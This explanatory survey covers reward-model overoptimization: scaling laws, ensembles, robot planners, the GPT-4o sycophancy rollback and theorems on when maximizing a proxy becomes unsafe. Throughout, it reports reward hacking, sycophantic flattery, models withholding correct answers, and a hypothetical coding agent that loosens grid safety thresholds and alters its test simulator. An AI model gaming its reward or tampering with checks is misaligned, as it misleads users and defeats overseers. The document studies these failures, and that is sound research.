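Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias propose one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (2026). Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and they trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They generated 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and found the *n* that gave the highest gold reward for each proxy. The gain in gold reward at that *n* grew roughly as √(log *M*), where *M* is the number of comparisons.

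The formula comes from a simple model in which the quality of each answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The best of *m* draws is on average at most σ√(2 log *m*) above the mean. Since *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* answers and give no information about others, the gain from them can't be much larger than σ√(2 log 2*M*). Limiting the KL divergence to *K* also caps the gain at σ√(2*K*), and the lower cap applies.

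Real reward models generalize to answers that nobody has compared. In the experiment, every test prompt was new to the proxies, so the derivation is at best an analogy and the case for the formula rests on how well it fits. For the smallest proxy with noise-free labels, the fits were:

| Peak gain grows with | Share of variation explained (*R*²) |
| --- | --- |
| √(log *M*) | 0.992 |
| log *M* | 0.990 |
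| √*M* | 0.803 |
| *M* | 0.571 |

The difference between the first two is not statistically significant. With noise added to the labels, plain log *M* fitted this proxy slightly better, by 0.954 to 0.951. For the larger proxies with noise-free labels, √(log *M*) fitted better by a statistically significant margin.

The growth is very slow under either formula. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons multiplies the data by 500 but raises √(log *M*) only from about 2.5 to 3.6. Repeating that improvement would take about 1.2 billion comparisons if this formula continued to hold, or 150 million if the gain grew with log *M*. More comparisons of the same kind will keep helping, but the number needed looks impractically large. The theory also implies that *K* should grow only as fast as log *M*. For best-of-*n*, a developer who wants to search through ten times as many answers therefore needs roughly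 ten times as many comparisons.

These results assume the developer chooses the pairs without knowing anything about their quality. They don't rule out faster progress from labelling the answers an optimizer finds. Aouad and colleagues leave human preferences and language model training for later work.

### Ensembles and shared mistakes

Another defence is to score each answer with several reward models. If the models make different mistakes, an answer that exploits a mistake in one should get low scores from the others.

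In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues tested ensembles of five proxies against a 7-billion-parameter gold model. In some runs they deliberately mislabelled 25 percent of the comparisons, because human annotators often disagree at about that rate. When they used the lowest of the five scores, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement, they saw no overoptimization with best-of-*n*, even at 12,500 answers. The plain average still led to overoptimization when the labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the first two methods also needed a small KL penalty to prevent overoptimization. A single reward model needed a penalty twenty times as large, which noticeably reduced performance.

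All five proxies came from the same pretrained model. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) asked whether more varied ensembles would do better. They pretrained five models with different random seeds, then trained five reward models from each. The reward models were about equally accurate on held-out comparisons, but two from different pretraining runs chose different answers as the best of 16 more than half the time.

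In a summarization task, ensembles of reward models worked better when their members were pretrained separately. A larger reward model scored the summaries picked by these ensembles above the original model's summaries 90 percent of the time. The rate was 87.3 percent for ensembles with shared pretraining and 85.3 percent for single reward models.

Reinforcement learning still led to outputs that exploited errors shared by every reward model in the ensemble. In the human comparison data for a chatbot, about 8 percent of both preferred and rejected answers were lists. After training against the ensemble, about half of the chatbot's answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length in the summarization task, but became shorter and contained fewer numbers in a task that rewarded factual accuracy. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles detect uncertainty near the boundary between good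 and bad answers, but that their members may all extrapolate in the same wrong direction far from the training data.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain why adding members cannot fix this. If *J* reward models have errors of variance σ² with an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their average error is

σ²(1/*J* + ρ(*J* − 1)/*J*).

With ρ = 0.5, five models reduce the variance to 0.6σ², and adding more cannot bring it below 0.5σ². Afrin and Shihab also prove that the scores alone cannot reveal a shared error. If every model overrates an answer by one point, the scores are the same as if the answer really were one point better, so detecting the error requires an outside check on quality.

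Shared errors can also make a model withhold good answers. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) reports that when language models used as judges treated a certain kind of correct answer as doubtful, training a model against those judges taught it to withhold such answers even though it had the knowledge to give them. Using a jury of several judges did not remove the problem.

Developers can try to correct an error once they know about it. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies, which would be easy enough to penalize. But in *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and Kochenderfer (2026) show that removing one bias, such as a bonus for length, can redirect optimization pressure onto another bias correlated with it, a problem much like the one Soares raised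 about patching a goal. They prove that tests on the original range of answers may not distinguish this substitution from success, even with access to the true reward. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed included the evidence needed to tell the two apart.

### A test with robots

Simulated robots allow a more direct test, because the simulator records how well the robot actually did. In *Goodhart in the Planner*, Bakshi and Bose (2026) started with policies that copy recorded behaviour. At each step, a planner tried 256 variations on what the policy would do next and gave more weight to those a learned reward model scored highly.

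The copying policy opened a drawer in all ten runs without any search. Bakshi and Bose then trained a reward model on one author's judgments of 300 pairs of clips. The drawer opened in all 20 runs with gentle search against this model, but in none with hard search. Across the tasks, the reward models had agreed with 75 to 97 percent of held-out labels, so their accuracy was of little use in predicting failures under hard search.

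Searching with the true reward improved on the copying policy in the drawer task, which shows that errors in the learned reward caused the failure there. The cause was less clear for a hopping robot, where hard search did worse than gentle search even with the true reward. More labels had mixed effects. With 2,000 computer-generated labels, hard search became safe in the drawer task but cut the true return from 977 to 319 in a plate-sliding task.

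Ensembles and several other defences helped in some tasks and hurt in others. The safest method limited the search according to how much the reward model's errors varied among the candidate plans. Bakshi and Bose estimated this variation from 100 ranked pairs. In the drawer and plate tasks, the method achieved 86 to 94 percent of the copying policy's return, so the robot would have done slightly better without any search. Labelling the planner's own trajectories helped most, which supports the case for fresh labels.

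### When the labels are wrong

Experiments that use a gold model in place of human judgment cannot detect the gold model's mistakes. Gao and colleagues give an example in which a language model answers the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of ten answers by proxy score was a sponge, which the gold model scored 0.48. The best of 30,000 was a pothole, described as a structural vulnerability that damages passing vehicles, and the gold model scored it 0.55. Results for single questions are noisy, but few people would rank the pothole above the sponge. This experiment leaves out the gap between labels and what people really want, which optimization can exploit.

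A similar problem appeared in a product in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery. In an earlier statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

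OpenAI's offline tests generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company launched it anyway. OpenAI finished the release on 25 April and began to withdraw the update three days later.

The case fits Goodhart's law, since OpenAI rewarded approval and got a model that won approval with worse answers. It fits the curves of Gao and colleagues less well, because OpenAI changed the mix of rewards rather than only optimizing harder against a fixed mix. It fits Soares's extremal case even less. Flattery is common and people often enjoy it, so the model did not need to discover a strange answer that no label covered.

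The harm was also reversible, and the full rollback took about a day. The experiments on language models likewise measured a decline in answer quality, far short of a catastrophe. Gao and colleagues did not expect adversarial effects, because they thought their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model on purpose. They warned that their formulas might fail for models that could.

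## Proofs about when an accurate reward model is unsafe to maximize

Each of these experiments covers particular reward models and tasks. A proof can cover every reward model that meets some condition, but it applies only when its assumptions hold. Several recent proofs start from the idea behind Soares's comparison with linear programming, that the best solution tends to lie at a corner of the set of possible solutions.

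### Corners in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the comparison is exact. Researchers usually describe a task as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward *R*(*s*, *a*) for taking action *a* in state *s*. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Let η(*s*, *a*) be how often a policy takes action *a* in state *s*, with later visits counting for less. The policy's expected return is then

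*J* = Σ η(*s*, *a*) × *R*(*s*, *a*).

This is a weighted sum of the visit frequencies. With finitely many states and actions, the frequencies that policies can achieve form a polytope, the many-dimensional version of a polygon. Each corner corresponds to a policy that always takes the same action in a given state. Finding the best policy is therefore a linear programming problem, and at least one corner is optimal.

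Maximizing a reward model that has a small error can produce a terrible policy. Van Roy (2025) gives an example with three states in the lecture notes *Reward Learning*, and the numbers here roughly match it. A robot waits 100 steps on average before it can move to a stepping stone, where it loses one point. From there it reaches a goal worth 1,000 points and starts again. It earns 999 points every 102 steps, or about 9.8 per step. Suppose the reward model wrongly gives 10 points for each step spent on the stepping stone. Under that model, staying there forever scores 10 per step, while completing the cycle scores only 9.9. A robot that maximizes the modeled reward therefore stays on the stepping stone and actually loses a point at every step, which is the worst possible result, even though the error was only about 1 percent of the range of rewards.

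People easily make this kind of error because they approve of states that lead somewhere good. Van Roy describes a system that learned to play the video game Montezuma's Revenge from human comparisons. Players must climb a ladder to reach a key, but the system got stuck at the top of the ladder.

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses the polytope to explain why the true reward often rises before it falls. The paper treats the proxy and the true reward as directions in the space of visit frequencies and measures the angle between them. If the angle is below 90 degrees, a policy that starts inside the polytope and moves in the proxy's direction gains true reward at first. When the policy reaches a face of the polytope, it can only continue along that face, which may lower the true reward.

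For example, suppose a cleaning robot has two hours, and a room takes one hour to sweep or two to mop. The true reward is one point for each swept room and three for each mopped room, but the proxy gives one point for either. The robot at first increases sweeping and mopping equally, until it runs out of time at two-thirds of a room each. The proxy score is then 1.33 and the true reward 2.67. After that, the robot can raise the proxy score only by replacing mopping with sweeping. It ends up sweeping two rooms, which raises the proxy score to 2 but lowers the true reward to 2. The true reward falls because the proxy gives too little weight to mopping, an ordinary activity. The decline doesn't require a degenerate case like Soares's tiny happy-looking figures.

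Karwowski and colleagues tested this in small simulated worlds, such as grids and random networks of up to 512 states. They made each proxy by mixing the true reward with another random reward. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of the experiments. That figure depends on how they generated the rewards, so it is not an estimate for real systems. The experiments do show that the pattern can appear without neural networks or human labels.

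If designers know that the angle is at most θ, they can prevent the decline by stopping once the proxy reward gained per unit of distance in the polytope falls below sin θ times the length of the proxy's reward vector. In the cleaning example, θ is about 27 degrees and the threshold is 0.63. The robot gains 1.41 per unit of distance before it runs out of time and 0.45 afterwards, so the rule stops it exactly where the true reward would start to fall.

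The rule prevented every decline in the experiments, but it gave up 10 to 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It stops optimization as soon as any true reward within the angle θ could fall, even if the actual one would have kept rising. If the real angle is larger than θ, the guarantee no longer holds.

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study proxies that omit some of the things people care about, when all of those things compete for limited resources. They prove that if optimization settles on a final state, every omitted thing ends at its lowest possible level. If there are also diminishing returns and those lowest levels are low enough, people end up worse off than they started.

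### Rare cases in the training data

Developers can measure a reward model's accuracy on its training distribution more easily than they can measure an angle. Lukas Fluri (2025), summarizing joint work with Leon Lang, Joar Skalse and others for the machine learning conference ICML, asks when such accuracy guarantees a good policy. Fluri and colleagues judge a policy by its regret, which is how far it falls short of the best policy by the true reward, on a scale from 0 (best) to 1 (worst).

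The definition of safety uses an allowed error ε, expressed as a fraction of the range of true rewards, and an allowed regret *L*. A data distribution is safe if, for every reward model whose average error on it is at most ε, maximizing that model always gives a policy with regret below *L*. A single reward model that meets the error limit but can lead to regret of *L* or more makes the distribution unsafe, however unlikely training is to produce that model.

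One of the theorems is reassuring. If every action in every state has some chance of appearing in the training data, the distribution is safe for a small enough ε. It is sufficient that

ε < (1 − γ)/√2 × (range of *J* / range of *R*) × *D*_min × *L*,

where γ is the discount factor for future rewards and *D*_min is the probability of the rarest case in the data. In a one-step problem, such as giving a single answer, 1 − γ becomes 1. Suppose the two ranges are equal, the rarest case has a probability of one in a million and the allowed regret is 0.1. The average error must then be below about 7 in 100 million.

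The requirement is this strict because mistakes on rare cases barely change the average error. Overrating a one-in-a-million case by a tenth of the full range adds one ten-millionth of that range to the average error, but it may be enough to give that case the highest score. A million random training examples would not include the case about 37 percent of the time. Fluri and colleagues prove that the bound is tight up to a factor of √2, so a better proof could not relax the requirement much.

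They also prove a negative result for any fixed ε. Suppose a policy has regret of at least *L*, and the cases it visits have a total probability below ε in the training data. A reward model could then give these cases the highest scores, be right about everything else, and still have an average error within ε.

Their example is a chatbot that should refuse to explain how to build a bomb. It could give the harmful answer in many styles, such as in another language or with a cat emoji in place of every space. The training data will contain hardly any answers in the emoji style, so a reward model could rate them highly with almost no effect on its training error. If the allowed error is ε and there are at least 1/ε such styles, every possible training distribution is unsafe, because the styles' probabilities add up to at most one and so at least one style must have a probability of ε or less.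 For an allowed error of 1 percent, 100 styles are enough.

With a KL penalty, or a similar penalty for moving away from a reference policy, a small enough error in the reward model guarantees that training improves on the reference policy, unless that policy is already optimal under the penalty. For a fixed error, a bad policy has to be rarer in the data with the penalty than without it to make the data distribution unsafe.

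In language models, rare answers can easily meet this condition. Under a KL penalty of strength β, the best policy multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(score/β) and rescales the results so they add up to one. A harmful answer that started at one in a million becomes more likely than all the others together if its score is about 14β higher than theirs. A reward model trained on comparisons can give it such a score with very little increase in average error, since the answer appears in few comparisons and the model gets only those wrong.

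These theorems describe the worst case. Fluri and colleagues do not estimate how likely training is to produce the bad reward model, and they expect deep learning to do better than the worst case. A network that has learned to give low scores to bomb instructions in ten languages will probably do the same in an eleventh. They offer the theorems as a possible explanation for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a chatbot to ignore its safety training, and as weak evidence that current methods are not ready for high-stakes use.

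Low training error therefore cannot guarantee that a reward model is safe to maximize in realistic problems, and confidence in the model has to be based on how networks generalize. Yudkowsky reached the same conclusion in 2008 by counting concepts.

### How much information a safe goal needs

High regret could mean a bad summary or a disaster. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) try to show when it means a disaster. They consider a goal that scores only outcomes and is fixed by a designer before the agent learns about its environment. The agent then learns everything about the environment and chooses the policy with the highest expected score.

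Catastrophe here means performance below some threshold between that of an agent acting at random and that of a superintelligent agent with a random goal. A humanoid robot that acts at random will fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot with a random goal would rearrange the world to suit that goal, and people would probably not survive. Random behaviour is safe because it takes skill to bring about an extreme outcome. Similarly, an incompetent coding agent working on the software for an electricity grid would struggle to get any change accepted, but a competent one with the goal of reducing outages might loosen the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then alter the simulator that tests its code.

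Marklund and colleagues assume that there is a large gap between the two levels. Their theorem concerns how much information about the true reward the proxy must carry to keep performance at or above the threshold *V*:

information ≥ (1/*p*) × [*V* log₂(*V*/*b*) + (1 − *V*) log₂((1 − *V*)/(1 − *b*))].

The baseline *b* is the average performance of a perfect optimizer with an uninformed goal, plus half a standard deviation. Attainability, *p*, is the chance that an agent who knows its environment can bring about the outcome most likely to be possible. Most outcomes will turn out to be impossible, so the designer has to identify about 1/*p* safe ones for at least one to be attainable. The expression in brackets is roughly the information needed for each.

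With a threshold of 0.5, a baseline of 0.01 and an attainability of one in a million, the bracketed term is 2.33 bits and the total is about 2.3 million bits. A comparison between two outcomes provides at most one bit, so the designer needs at least 2.3 million comparisons, about eight times as many as Aouad and colleagues used in their largest experiment. Collecting that many would be expensive but feasible.

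Marklund and colleagues think the real requirement is far larger. They suggest that specifying one outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and that a designer might have to specify millions or billions of outcomes. Nobody has measured these quantities, so the theorem shows what the danger depends on but not how great it is.

The theorem also requires the rewards of different outcomes to be independent. An agent that learned that one future is good would then learn nothing about a future that differs by a single leaf, so it could not generalize. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption in an extension that sorts outcomes into known groups. Outcomes in the same group have the same reward, but rewards are still independent between groups, and *p* becomes the chance of reaching a group. They argue that *p* could remain just as small, because similar outcomes tend to be possible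 or impossible together.

This is plausible for narrow groups, but a capable agent could probably reach a group as broad as "people remain alive and free" in many environments. With *p* at 0.5, the bound falls from 2.3 million bits to less than five. But five bits would not be enough to make the agent safe. The extension assumes the groups are already defined, and teaching a machine where their boundaries lie is a large part of what Yudkowsky and Soares considered difficult.

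Another assumption is that the proxy contains no information about the environment beyond what the true reward reveals. In practice, people label futures they consider possible, and language models learn about human values and the world from the same text. Either source of information could reduce the number of outcomes a designer has to cover.

Real agents are also imperfect optimizers, which can help. Marklund and colleagues prove that, for any limit on information above zero, there is a proxy within that limit and a level of optimization pressure at which the agent does better than the best policy chosen with no information. This result, which they call Goldilocks' Law, requires only that the best uninformed policies sometimes differ in value. It does not identify the right level of pressure or guarantee a large gain, but it is consistent with the rise and fall of gold reward in the experiments.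 Marklund and colleagues also note that developers often freeze a system after training, so it may not be optimizing any explicit goal when people use it.

### Distrusting unusual answers

Developers could search widely but distrust high scores for answers that the training data barely cover. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, work out how much this can achieve. Let ε now be the reward model's root-mean-square error on the reference model's answers, and let *C* be a coverage number that is larger when the reference model rarely produces good answers. In the worst case, no method of choosing answers can get regret much below √*C* × ε.

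Their bound on regret for best-of-*n* has two parts. One shrinks roughly as *C*/*n*, because larger samples contain better answers, and the other grows as √*n* × ε, because larger samples also contain more errors. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.01, the growing part is about 0.1 at *n* = 100, ignoring constants. At *n* = 10,000 it is about 1, which is the largest regret possible, so the bound no longer guarantees anything.

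Their alternative multiplies each answer's original probability by

max(0, (score − λ)/β),

where β sets the level of caution and λ makes the probabilities add up to one. The multiplier grows in proportion to the score, whereas under a KL penalty it grows exponentially. With scores from 0 to 1 and β at 0.01, no answer can become more than about 100 times as likely as before, which is also the limit for a quantilizer that draws from the top 1 percent. A harmful answer that started at one in a million stays below about one in 10,000, whatever its score.

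This method achieves the best possible regret up to a constant factor, and its guarantee does not weaken as *n* grows. But the ideal β depends on *C* and ε, which developers usually don't know. The method also needs more samples, on the order of 1/ε instead of 1/ε^(2/3). When ε is 0.01, that is about 100 samples instead of 22. It also holds back excellent answers that are as rare as the harmful ones.

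In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) question whether Huang and colleagues' method justifies its extra complexity. They judge methods by win rate, which is how often the chosen answer is truly better than one from the reference model. By this standard, best-of-*n* is optimal if developers choose *n* well, and Huang and colleagues' method can do much worse. Best-of-*n* still fails when *n* is too large, so Sriraman and Block propose a simpler restriction that provably prevents this.

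Win rate, a natural measure for chatbots, counts a slightly worse answer and a disastrous one as the same loss, so a method with an excellent win rate could still cause an occasional disaster.

### Learning preferences during use

Marklund and colleagues' bound applies to a goal fixed in advance. An agent that keeps learning what people want doesn't need to know the value of every possible outcome before it starts. Van Roy illustrates this with King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold. A genie unsure what the king wanted could have asked whether he meant even his food.

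Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that regularly updating the robot's proxy can work in their model. At each update, the person gives the robot a new proxy that covers whatever matters most at that point. The person's situation keeps improving as long as the robot wastes no resources and changes the world slowly compared with the time between updates. If the robot might destroy something valuable for a tiny gain in the proxy, the person can guarantee no harm only by switching it off immediately. The robot must also not interfere with the updates, which is the problem of correction that Soares left open.

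This approach is slower and requires human attention, and it depends on people noticing what has gone wrong while they can still reverse it. Van Roy suggests that AI systems could help by debating which of two long sequences of actions is better, so that a person only has to judge the debate. Marklund and colleagues leave open when continual updating would prevent a catastrophe.

### The objection to maximizing a grader

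Some alignment researchers think these proofs concern a kind of agent that nobody should build. They think it is a mistake to design an agent that searches all possible plans for the one a grader scores highest, because the agent is then looking for the grader's errors while its designers try to remove them. They compare such an agent to a child who wants his mother to think he works hard. As he gets cleverer, he finds easier ways to influence her opinion, while a child who cares about the work itself has no reason to look for them.

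They add that people choosing what to do tomorrow consider only a few plans, rely on habits that have worked before and avoid lines of thought that seem likely to mislead them. An agent that wanted diamonds and knew its own judgment was fallible would expect a search of all plans to turn up one that only appeared to produce diamonds, so it would have a reason to search in some other way.

Critics reply that a narrower search reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Any agent that plans must compare some options and choose one that looks good, which favours options it overrates. People search narrowly and still fall for scams and invent destructive ideologies. An AI system that did the work of a whole society would have to consider far more plans, many of them unlike anything in its training. No one knows how to reliably give a system the second child's values, either. Developers train systems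 by rewarding behaviour that scores well, and training is itself a slow search for whatever the grader rates highly.

The objection is right that the perfect maximizer in the proofs is a poor model of how people or today's language models plan. However, the proposed alternative needs an agent that can tell where its own judgment is unreliable. Huang and colleagues can estimate this for single answers by checking how often a reference model produces them, but nobody has a comparable measure for long plans in an unfamiliar world.
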